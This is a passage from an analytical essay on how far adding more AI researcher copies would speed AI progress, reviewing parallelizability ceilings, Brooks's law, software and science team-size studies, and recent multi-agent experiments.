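Greenblatt's point that labor still matters after so much growth in compute also counts against models with a low σ. By his estimates, compute for AI experiments grew 10,000 to 100,000 times as much in 13 years as the number of people working on frontier AI. If compute and labor could barely replace each other, one of them should have become a hard limit long ago. Companies would also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, which Greenblatt thinks is clearly false.

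A commenter replied that changes in quantities have to be compared with changes in prices, as Whitfill and Wu's method does. Greenblatt's point about budgets meets that requirement and is consistent with Whitfill and Wu's first estimate. Davidson found the objection compelling for models that use raw compute, and concluded that σ in such models should be above about 0.83. The AI Futures Model's central value is 0.87.

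As in the slow-company dispute, the objection is weaker if only large experiments count. Davidson guesses that companies can run no more of them than a decade ago, while effective labor has grown perhaps tenfold. Extra researchers would then still be useful today, even with a σ of 0.71. Counting only large experiments would also explain why companies keep spending more on compute, since they need more of it to run the same number of them. How much a big AI workforce could do therefore depends heavily on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

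This question remains open in newer models. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes it from an existing model of AI automation instead of estimating it. This σ measures how well work on one research task makes up for too little work on another. Knowing it exactly would remove 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. But the only compute in Tadepalli's model is what runs the AI researchers, so the 2% figure doesn't show how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research.

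*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the ability of AI researchers from their number, and treats effective labor as proportional to the computing power that runs them. It estimates how much extra ability is worth compared with extra copies by combining results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. It suggests measuring directly how much AI speeds up research from start to finish.

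## Whether there is a ceiling on useful parallel research

These forecasts use constant exponents. At a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises effective effort by 41%, whether a company starts with ten or ten million. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues that this can't hold indefinitely as the number of researchers grows.

Trammell's example is a robot factory that wants to make its robots more cheaply. Suppose its engineers normally take a year to double its productivity. Ten minutes is about 53,000 times shorter, so at a λ of 0.5, the standard equation implies that

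53,000² ≈ 2.8 billion

times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. No real team could, however large. Someone has to think of an improvement, install it and test it, and the factory would probably need several rounds of this before its productivity doubled.

Chan and colleagues accept the point. They note that economists have checked these equations against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion. The equations also imply that infinite labor yields infinite progress in finite time. But they may still work well for 30 times as many workers even if they fail for billions of times as many. Trammell expects automated research to produce a technological explosion anyway, and mainly doubts that past growth rates can show when it would happen.

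### Parallelization technology

Trammell, who develops the full model in a paper called *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, adds a second quantity to the standard equation. Parallelization technology is whatever allows people or AIs to divide research, work on the parts at the same time, and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents on one project. The scarcer of the two quantities sets the effective research input:

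effective input = min(R, P)

R is the raw research input, and P is the most input that current parallelization technology can put to use. Extra researchers help as much as the standard equation implies while R is below P, but once R reaches P, they add nothing until the technology improves.

There is a limit to how much AI research can usefully be done in parallel, partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and partly because a million researchers would each need something useful to do and would have to learn from each other's results. A company with enough chips can't avoid this limit by trying everything at once. Trammell calculates that even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes a related argument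 from complexity theory, which distinguishes problems that many processors can solve quickly together from those that seem to need a long chain of steps.

Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough in the past that a shortage of researchers limited research more than the difficulty of dividing work among them. It had time to improve because the number of researchers grew slowly. According to Chan and colleagues, that number took seven decades to grow a hundredfold in the United States, while a fully automated AI workforce might grow that much in months or years. Exponents estimated from this slow growth may therefore include the benefit of better ways to divide work, which a company that multiplied its staff overnight would not yet have.

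### Three possible outcomes

In the simplest model of self-improving AI, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality doubles R. The result then depends on how quickly P grows.

Chan and colleagues provide numbers for the case without a ceiling. They average estimates from three fields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these exponents, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Because ideas get harder to find, the effective input has to grow 1.65-fold with each doubling to keep progress steady.

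The table adds Trammell's ceiling to this calculation. It keeps Chan and colleagues' assumption that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and also assumes that the AI workforce starts exactly at the ceiling.

| Outcome | Growth in P per doubling of software quality | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual explosion | 2x or more | 76% | 17 months |
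| A slower explosion | 1.82x | 87% | 32 months |
| Faster growth that doesn't keep accelerating | 1.65x | 100% | Never |

The usual explosion requires parallelization technology to improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates more gradually. If it only keeps up with the growing difficulty, progress settles at a constant rate, which may be much faster than it was with human researchers. Progress would slow down if the technology improved by less than 1.65x.

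These growth rates for P are close together, and nobody has measured the real one. The λ of 1.40 is also suspect, because it would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which can't be true if they get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues warn that such estimates may count gains from the growing supply of chips as gains from software research. If the ratio of λ to β is lower, parallelization technology would have to improve faster to sustain an explosion.

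In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a different reason why acceleration can't go on forever. AI improves itself in rounds, and each round takes time. Ord proves that if a round can't get shorter than some minimum, progress never becomes infinite by any fixed date, no matter how much AI improves in each round. He thinks such a minimum is likely and that AI would eventually improve at a very fast but constant rate. This resembles Trammell's third outcome, except that the limit is the length of a round rather than the number of researchers. Neither argument shows how fast progress would be when it stopped accelerating.

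### Logarithmic returns

The penalty for extra researchers could also get steadily worse without ever becoming a hard ceiling. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider this possibility in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and credit it to Trammell.

Their main forecast is that AI will bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. With a constant λ of 3/4, this requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows by a factor of ten million in the ten years after AI matches human researchers, producing more than 300 years' worth of progress, so the forecast has a wide margin for error.

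In the footnote, they imagine that a growing workforce does the most divisible research first. Each addition to the workforce has less divisible work left to do, until almost everything depends on experiments that have to follow one another. They represent this by making the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of research effort:

g = θ ln(S)

S is research effort and θ (theta) is a constant. They choose the units of S so that the exponent is still 3/4 at today's level of effort. Each doubling of effort then raises the rate of progress by the same amount, about half of today's rate. Ten million times the effort is about 23 doublings, which raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, or 13 times today's rate. With a constant exponent of 3/4, the same increase in effort would initially make progress almost 180,000 times as fast.

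MacAskill and Moorhouse need a tenfold speedup, and 13 is only slightly more than that, so they write that the case "no longer seems clear", especially because this formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The case is somewhat weaker still, because progress would reach 13 times today's rate only at the end of the decade. If research effort grew at a steady rate until then, progress would average about seven times today's rate, and the decade would bring about 70 years' worth of progress at today's rate. The logarithm is only an illustration and isn't based on data, but there is also no data supporting the constant exponent at this scale.

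### From 1,000 researchers to a million

The difference between these rules depends on how much the workforce grows. The table shows the increase in effective effort for a company that starts with 1,000 researchers.

| Rule | 30,000 researchers | 1 million researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant λ of 0.5 | 5.5x | 32x |
| Logarithmic, with an exponent of 0.5 at the start | 2.7x | 4.5x |
| Effort proportional to the logarithm of headcount | 1.5x | 2x |
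| λ of 0.5 up to a ceiling of 10,000 researchers | 3.2x | 3.2x |
| Ceiling already reached at 1,000 | 1x | 1x |

If effort is proportional to the logarithm of headcount, a million researchers do only twice as much as a thousand, because a million has six zeros and a thousand has three. A constant exponent of 0.5 gives 32x for the same increase. Part of that gap exists because the logarithmic rule starts with a lower exponent, equivalent to just 0.14 at 1,000 researchers. A logarithmic rule that starts with an exponent of 0.5 gives 4.5x, which is still only about a seventh of 32x.

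The company in AI 2027 goes from about 1,700 human researchers to 50,000 AI agents, so the relevant column is the one for 30,000 researchers. The rules give much closer results there. Under the logarithmic rule that starts at 0.5, adjusted for scarce chips with Kokotajlo and Lifland's exponent of 0.57, the extra copies would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.8. This is within their interval of 1.5 to 6, and would lower the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher from 25 to about 15. If human teams had already reached the ceiling and AIs could do no better, the extra copies would add nothing and the multiplier would be about 8.

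The leading AI companies probably haven't reached a ceiling. They employ thousands of researchers and keep competing to hire more, which would make little sense if an extra researcher contributed nothing. This is weak evidence, since some of the new staff work on products and hiring people also keeps them away from rivals. It also doesn't show whether a company could use 50,000 researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that even millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on progress. The paper seems right about this, but those researchers could have a large effect even if most of them were redundant.

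A ceiling would matter more at the workforce sizes that Chan and colleagues consider. They estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000. This gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AIs cost about as much to run as today's models. On the same basis, AI 2027's 50,000 agents would count as 1.5 million researchers, since each is 30 times as fast as a person. But the company would only have to find separate work for 50,000 at a time, so running fewer, faster copies is a way to stay below a ceiling on headcount.

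### How AIs could raise the ceiling

Trammell grants that AIs may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows about a project, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. Replacing human researchers with AIs could therefore cause a large, sudden rise in the ceiling. But Trammell objects that the workforce could keep growing after this jump and eventually reach the new ceiling.

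That objection does little to weaken AI 2027's multiplier of 25, which describes a company at a single moment. If the change from people to AIs raised the ceiling at least thirtyfold, the company could use all its extra copies. After that, the number of copies in the scenario rises only from 200,000 to 330,000, while each copy becomes faster and more skilled. Trammell's argument is a bigger problem for models in which progress accelerates mainly because the company can run more and more researchers.

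Even if adding more researchers stops helping, better researchers could still speed up progress. Trammell notes that AIs could improve their research taste much faster than people can, and most of AI 2027's later speedup comes from taste. AIs also presumably wouldn't leave to start competing companies, and some economic models suggest that progress would be considerably faster without such departures. Trammell also expects that further training could eventually make a team of AIs more varied than a human team of the same size.

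AIs could also work on better ways to parallelize research. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), for example, agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles wrote programs for AI chips that had 2 to 28% lower latency than those written by agents working independently. This shows that organization matters, but it doesn't measure how many more agents the better-organized team could use. Improving coordination is also research, so it has the same limits as other research. For an explosion to continue at full speed, these improvements would have to keep doubling the ceiling about as often as the workforce doubles.

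### An experiment with growing teams of agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period and measuring how much progress each group makes. One suitable problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The experiment would show at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how far investment can move that point.

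As with the historical data, wasted effort is hard to separate from the problem getting harder, since a larger group uses up the easy improvements sooner. Comparing how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same result would avoid this. If one agent needs ten days to make NanoGPT train twice as fast and ten agents need two days, the ten agents supply five times the effective effort of one, a λ of 0.7.

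Experimenters could then distinguish between the rules by comparing groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Each tenfold increase in agents would multiply effective effort by the same factor under a constant exponent, add the same amount under a logarithmic rule, and add nothing at a ceiling. The experimenters would also have to decide whether each agent gets its own chips. If the supply of chips stays fixed as agents are added, a flat result could mean that the agents ran out of either useful work or chips.

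The results might not carry over to a whole AI company. NanoGPT offers fewer separate directions to explore than frontier research, so a group might run out of useful work sooner. But its experiments are short and its results are easy to score, which makes the work easier to divide.

Trammell's paper suggests that the history of improvements to NanoGPT could provide evidence too. If each of two improvements helps just as much without the other, separate teams could have found them at the same time. If one is useful only once the other is in place, researchers probably had to find them in order. Mostly independent improvements would suggest that a much larger group could have made the same progress much sooner.

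## What happened when people were added to software and science teams

The best-known account of adding people to a software project comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. When the project fell behind schedule, Brooks added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it even more. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which became known as Brooks's law, though he called it an outrageous oversimplification.

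### Why late projects get later

New programmers have to learn how a project works, and they learn it from colleagues who would otherwise be writing code. Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left when five more join. If the newcomers produce nothing for those two months and each takes up half of one colleague's time, the team completes 15 person-months of work instead of 20 and needs another ten days to finish.

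With a year of work left, the same five people would shorten the project to nine months. Brooks's law therefore applies to projects that end too soon for new people to make up the time spent training them. This is a narrower claim than diminishing returns. A company planning years of research could ignore Brooks's law and still find that its thousandth researcher adds less than its tenth.

Other losses last as long as the team does. Some work is hard to divide, because one step needs the result of another. People who work on related parts also have to keep each other informed, and a team of n people contains

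n(n − 1)/2

pairs who might need to talk. That is 45 pairs for 10 people and about 20 billion for 200,000. When AI 2027's company goes from 1,700 human researchers to 50,000 AI agents, the number of workers grows 30-fold and the number of pairs about 870-fold.

If every pair needed ten minutes of conversation a week, each member of a ten-person team would spend an hour and a half talking. In a team of 241, conversation would fill the 40-hour week. Output would peak at about 120 people and then fall, whereas under a constant parallel exponent it would keep rising as people were added.

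Real organizations avoid this by limiting who has to talk to whom. If each person reports to one manager, 200,000 people need only about 200,000 connections. But with ten people under each manager, there would be six layers of management, and details can get lost at each one. Brooks suggested what he called a surgical team, in which a few specialists make most of the changes to the code and everyone else supports them.

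### Estimates from company projects

Barry Boehm's COCOMO models, which companies use to predict the cost of software, assume that the work a project takes grows as a power of the program's size. At a power of 1.1, for example, a program twice as long would take 2.14 times the work. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) reports that Boehm found diseconomies of scale. But a longer program can be harder to write for reasons unrelated to the number of people working on it, so an exponent for program size can't be converted directly into λ.

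Even the direction of the effect can depend on the analysis. In noisy data, predicting effort from program size often makes effort seem to grow more slowly than size, as if bigger projects were more efficient. Predicting size from effort can make the same projects seem less efficient as they get bigger. Lavazza and colleagues, whose study Gut and Goldman review, found no statistically reliable effect of scale for most of the industry projects they examined.

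A formula used by QSM, a company that sells tools for estimating software projects, comes closer to what AI 2027 needs, because it relates effort to time for a program of fixed size. In QSM's *Familiar Metric Management*, a team's productivity is inversely proportional to

effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3)

If productivity stays the same, finishing a project in half the time takes 16 times the total effort, and therefore 32 times as many people, because they have half as long to do the work. Project speed therefore grows only as the number of staff to the power of 0.2, so 30 times the staff would make a project about twice as fast.

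QSM's records suggest that larger teams can even be slower. In one QSM comparison, projects with five to seven people took 11.6 months on average, while those with 15 to 20 took 16.3 months. The smaller teams also used only about a quarter as much labor. In an analysis of 491 completed projects, QSM found that teams of three to seven were best for programs of 35,000 to 95,000 lines. These comparisons can't show how the same project would have gone with more people, because managers may assign large teams to the hardest projects or add people when a project is already in trouble.

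### Opposite results from open-source software

Open-source projects leave a public record of who changed which code and when. Two groups at ETH Zürich used these records to study team size and came to opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. For each five-day period, they compared the number of active contributors with the number of commits, the batches of changes that programmers submit. On average, output grew as the number of contributors to the power of 4/3, so a team twice as large produced 2.5 times as much. The effect was weaker in large groups.

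They suggest two explanations. One person's work can prompt more work from others, for instance when a new feature contains a bug that someone else fixes. A larger group is also more likely to include one of the rare people who contribute far more than everyone else.

Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer (2016) examined 58 projects with more than 50 contributors each, covering over 580,000 commits by more than 30,000 people. They measured output by the number of characters each commit changed, and team size by the number of people who had contributed in the previous 295 days. In all 58 projects, total output grew more slowly than the team, so output per person fell.

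Maillart and Sornette replied in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) that the studies disagreed because they covered different projects. They argued that output grows faster than the team only up to about 30 to 50 developers, and that Scholtes's group had deliberately chosen larger projects.

Gut and Goldman tested this by applying both methods to both sets of projects. They also corrected a likely source of bias in each method. Sornette's group had kept only statistically significant results, which removed many estimates close to zero. Scholtes's group had included each project's first months, when a few people often upload code they wrote earlier, so small teams looked unusually productive. The table shows the share of projects in which output grew faster than the team.

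| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's original | 99% | 95% |
| Sornette's, keeping insignificant results | 91% | 72% |
| Scholtes's original | 18% | 0% |
| Scholtes's, leaving out the first 330 days | 43% | 19% |

The results depended more on the method than on the choice of projects. Sornette's method finds increasing returns in nearly all of Scholtes's large projects, and Scholtes's method finds diminishing returns in most of Sornette's. The methods still disagree after the corrections.

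The two groups defined a team differently, which probably explains part of the remaining gap. Sornette's group counted only people who contributed during the same five days. Anything that makes a project busy, such as an approaching release, raises both the number of active people and their output, so the benefit of a larger team looks larger than it is. Scholtes's group counted people who might have contributed only once, months earlier. They still found diminishing returns after excluding one-time contributors, but many of the remaining volunteers may have worked very little. An AI company would pay for its copies by the hour and wouldn't keep idle ones running, so inactive members should lower its average output less than they would in a group of volunteers.

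### A larger sample

Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer returned to the question with Christoph Gote in *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote et al., 2022). They selected 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 members, so that small, medium and large teams were all well represented. They compared eight measures of output, including commits, lines changed and code complexity. All eight showed output per person falling as teams grew.

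Their main estimate is that doubling a team lowers output per person by 22 to 30%, so total output grows as team size to a power between 0.48 and 0.64. This estimate holds constant how many colleagues' code each person edits and how much of their editing is on code that someone else wrote.

Both normally change when a team grows, so the estimate doesn't directly measure what happens when a company adds people. The first adjustment also removes some of the variation in output that the analysis is supposed to explain, because someone who writes more code will usually end up editing the code of more colleagues. Without the adjustments, doubling the team lowers output per person by only 13 to 21%, which gives an exponent of 0.66 to 0.80. But team size alone explains at most about a ninth of the variation in output per person across projects.

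Gote and colleagues also suggest why other studies found increasing returns. People who work with more colleagues' code tend to be more productive, and small teams offer fewer colleagues to work with. In a sample of mostly small projects, productivity could therefore rise with team size even if it falls with team size among people with the same number of collaborators. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. It can't be the whole explanation, because Sornette's method also finds increasing returns in the large projects.

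The table compares these estimates.

| Estimate | What grows with the team | Exponent | 30 times the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| QSM's formula | Speed of a fixed project | 0.2 | 2.0x |
| Gote and colleagues, with adjustments | Amount of code changed | 0.48 to 0.64 | 5.1x to 8.8x |
| Gote and colleagues, team size alone | Amount of code changed | 0.66 to 0.80 | 9.4x to 15x |
| Sornette and colleagues | Number of commits | 1.33 | 93x |

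AI 2027's implied λ of about 0.56 is in the middle of Gote and colleagues' adjusted range. Greenblatt's 0.4 is below that range but above QSM's figure. He didn't name the software engineering studies he had in mind, and none that reports this number has been found.

None of these exponents measures research progress. Ten people who each write a version of the same feature produce ten times the code but only one feature, so measures of code miss much of the loss from duplicated work. They would also miss most of the benefit of a good idea that takes three lines to implement. The largest team in Gote and colleagues' sample had 1,711 members, almost exactly the number of human researchers at AI 2027's company before it adds any AI agents, so the best data on team size stop at about the forecast's starting point.

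### Small and large teams in science

Studies of science use citations to estimate how much a piece of work changed its field. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2019. They used a disruption index, which looks at whether later papers cite a paper instead of the older work it built on, or together with it:

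D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. A paper scores 1 if it completely replaces the work before it and −1 if others always cite it along with its references.

As teams grew from one to fifty members, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Part of the drop occurred because large teams do different kinds of research, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and adjusted for topic. The main exceptions were engineering and computing. Researchers in those fields often publish at conferences, which the journal data didn't include, so the result is weaker evidence about AI research than about most of science.

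Citations also suggest diminishing returns within a team. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited. If each team member spent as much time on the paper as a solo author would, five people working separately would produce five times as many of these papers as the team. In practice, team members often work on several papers at once, so the difference is smaller.

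In October 2026, Huang and Xie (2026) disputed the finding about disruption in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, arguing that it is largely an artifact of how the index works. Larger teams cite more references, so a later paper that cites their work is more likely to also cite one of those references, which lowers the score even if the work is just as original. When Huang and Xie randomly removed references until teams of every size had similar lists, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They got the same result with a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the scores. The new index was also better at identifying prizewinning papers.

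Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the new index rates almost every important paper as disruptive. The original index classed 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers as building on earlier work, but the new one gave 106 of them a positive score, meaning disruptive. One of them reported making a much larger version of a new state of matter that another group had just produced. The new index favors such papers because it weights obscure and famous references equally, and a paper easily gets more attention than an obscure reference.

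Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references. Those with several authors were still more likely to be among the 5% that most strongly developed earlier work, especially if they had ten or more authors. This is good evidence that reference lists don't explain the whole difference. But it doesn't show that large teams are less likely to write highly disruptive papers, since a group can have more papers at both extremes.

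Whether small teams have better ideas matters less for AI 2027 than it may seem. If they do, a company with 50,000 agents can organize them into 10,000 teams of five, though it still needs 10,000 projects worth doing.

### Crowded fields

The growth of a whole field is therefore a closer comparison. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that the most-cited papers changed more slowly in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

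They propose two reasons. People who have too much to read rely on papers they already know, and judge new work by how it relates to those papers. When many new ideas arrive at the same time, each gets less attention, so few spread far enough for the whole field to notice.

Larger fields had a much smaller share of highly disruptive papers. Multiplying that share by the number of papers in a field gives a rough estimate of how many highly disruptive papers the field produced.

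| New papers a year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The first tenfold increase in papers multiplies the number of highly disruptive ones by about 4 (an exponent of 0.61), and the next multiplies it by less than 2 (an exponent of 0.22). If these numbers are right, returns diminish faster as a field grows, as they do under the logarithmic rule. A forecast with a constant λ would then be too optimistic about very large workforces.

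There is reason for caution because the calculation uses the same disputed index and counts papers rather than researchers. If papers in large fields have longer reference lists, that could also explain some of the decline. Chu and Evans found that field size had an effect beyond that of time, but they acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out other causes. A famous paper may also stay at the top of the rankings because everyone uses its method, even while the field advances quickly.

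### Which of these problems would AI copies have?

Training newcomers is the problem AI copies would most clearly avoid, since each copy can start with what the others know. In the late-project example, five programmers who were useful immediately would help the team finish in 40 days instead of delaying it to 70. Brooks's law, in its strict sense, is therefore a poor guide to adding AI copies.

Working on each other's code should also be easier for AI copies. Gote and colleagues found lower productivity in teams whose members mostly edited code that others had written. A copy would probably have written similar code itself, and could read the logs to find out why another copy made a choice.

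Communication would become faster and more accurate, but it would still take time. If each of 50,000 agents wrote a 500-token summary of its work every day, an agent that read them all would get through 25 million tokens a day. Chan and colleagues estimate that a researcher's day takes 500,000 tokens, so an agent working 30 times as fast as a person would use about 15 million tokens a day for its research. Models can read much faster than they write, so reading the summaries would take much less time than writing 25 million tokens. But the company would still need some way to decide which agents should know what, which is much of what managers do now.

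Running more copies does not shorten a chain of experiments that depend on one another. AIs might plan projects with fewer dependencies, but that would come from their skill at planning, not from the number of copies.

Copies of one model are so alike that duplicated ideas could be a worse problem for them than for people. One of Sornette and colleagues' explanations for increasing returns is that a growing human team is more likely to find an exceptional contributor, but adding copies of the same model doesn't improve that chance. AI 2027 already uses a separate factor for the benefit of having only excellent researchers, so that benefit should not be counted again as a benefit of adding copies.

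The crowding that Chu and Evans describe would also take a different form among AI copies. They could read every paper and wouldn't need to cite famous work to advance their careers. But a company can test only as many ideas as its chips allow, so a good idea might wait behind thousands of others unless the AIs were very good at judging which to try first.

### The case for fully automated firms

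In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people underestimate what AIs could do together because they focus too much on how smart each one will be. A company could copy its best engineer, with all of that person's unwritten knowledge, or copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy a different project.

Patel's main example is an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The human Pichai can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI Pichai could review every change to the code and plan every product. A central version would send out specialized copies and absorb what they learned, through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. If this worked, each copy would need to communicate only with the center, so 200,000 workers would need about 200,000 connections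 instead of 20 billion. Patel also expects that copies of one AI would share the company's goals, whereas human employees often pursue their own.

This is a strong argument that an AI company could avoid many of the drawbacks of a large human organization, but a weaker one for a high λ. The center would have to understand 200,000 reports and combine them into one plan, a large task that may be hard to divide. A company run by one mind would also have that mind's blind spots in every department. Patel suggests in a footnote that perfect communication may not be desirable, because having to put an idea into words forces the speaker to work out what matters.

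Patel's examples also mostly involve work that is easy to separate. A hundred copies of a talented founder could start companies in a hundred industries without getting in each other's way. OpenBrain's copies are all trying to improve the same series of AI models, so they are more likely to make the same discovery or need each other's results. Patel cites historical evidence that larger populations come up with more ideas, but the people in those populations differed from one another.

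Patel accepts that a company's internal plans need regular correction from outside, which today comes from profits and losses. In AI research, much of that correction comes from experiments, and sharing knowledge perfectly would not supply more chips to run them. The essay is also about companies staffed entirely by AIs that can do almost anything a person can, so some of the advantages may arrive well after the first superhuman AI researcher. Patel was only 25% confident that it roughly described how such companies would work.

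AI 2027's numbers imply a limit on the speedup from better coordination. If 30 times as many copies coordinated well enough to match a 30-fold increase in speed, they would multiply progress by 7 instead of 3, which would raise the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier from 25 to about 60. Any further increase would have to come from more chips, better use of them, or better researchers.

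## Experiments with many AI agents working at once

The effect of adding parallel workers is easier to test with AI agents than with human researchers, because anyone with enough chips can start 30 times as many agents, while no company can hire 30 times as many researchers overnight. Recent experiments have run up to 256 agents at once, with the agents making separate attempts at the same problem, working on different problems, or building one thing together. Each of these three designs measures something different about the parallel exponent λ.

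### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt has a probability p of success, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

When success is rare, extra attempts are worth nearly as much as the first. If p is 1%, at least one of 30 attempts succeeds 26% of the time, so λ is close to 1. With 300 attempts, the chance rises to 95%, less than four times as high, and further attempts add little. If the model can't solve the problem at all, more attempts don't help.

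Many research tasks produce a score instead of a simple success or failure. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, for 12 hours each on 12 tasks that included machine learning, chip programming and formal mathematics. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores on average

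μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase therefore adds less than the last. In the experiments, 50 agents achieved 81 to 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved.

The benefit also depends on how much the attempts differ. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on these tasks, but its runs varied so little that repeating them added little. Many copies of an excellent, consistent model might gain less from independent attempts than today's weaker models do.

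Keeping the best attempt also requires a way to recognize it. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. About ten out of every 11 accepted answers will then be wrong, however many attempts the company makes.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) examined how unreliable checking affects AI agents in machine learning competitions. It ranked each result against human entrants, with 100 as the top. When agents scored their own work, their average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When a fixed test that the agents couldn't see scored them instead, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Without that test, the longer search had mostly found solutions with lucky scores. AI companies often face a harder version of this problem, because checking whether a method works on large models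 can take a lot of chips.

### Many separate problems

When every problem is separate, λ is close to 1 almost by definition. With enough chips, 4,000 copies can attempt 4,000 problems in about the time one copy needs for one, without communicating. This produces more results until the company runs out of suitable problems, but it doesn't solve any particular problem sooner.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) predicted that AI developers would probably be the first to run agents across whole research fields, starting with the most suitable ones. Its hypothetical example was a developer giving agents in a hundred fields the prompt "make important progress". Theoretical mathematics suits this approach unusually well because most of the work needs no experiments. An AI company could also have its agents look for thousands of separate improvements, but it would have to test those improvements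 on a limited supply of chips and then make them work together in one model.

Searching for security flaws is similar, since one agent's discovery rarely depends on another's. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate, using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so most of the group's advantage came from choosing where to look.

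### Many agents on one task

Experiments in which agents work together are the closest to what AI 2027's company does. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Each team had the same total amount of thinking as a single agent, so each member had less. A team that did as well as the single agent would have lost nothing by dividing the work, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.

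| Task | Best kind of team, compared with one agent | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions were easy to divide, since one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of steps, such as looking up the recipe for a wall, placing six blocks and crafting it. In one team, an agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and the third did the only necessary step.

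On average, the teams did about as well as single agents (−0.3%), but this average depends entirely on the mix of tasks. The study is also weak evidence about long research projects. Each trial used about 4,800 tokens, around 1% of what Chan and colleagues estimate for a researcher's daily work, so even a few messages used much of the token budget. The main comparisons used teams of up to four agents, and a separate test used up to nine.

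Larger groups do better when they can work for longer, but only up to a point. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a team of ten agents scored 79.0 on average on a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, while the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1. Both groups had the same amount of time, but the team members could post their findings on a forum. However, teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried them. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30%.

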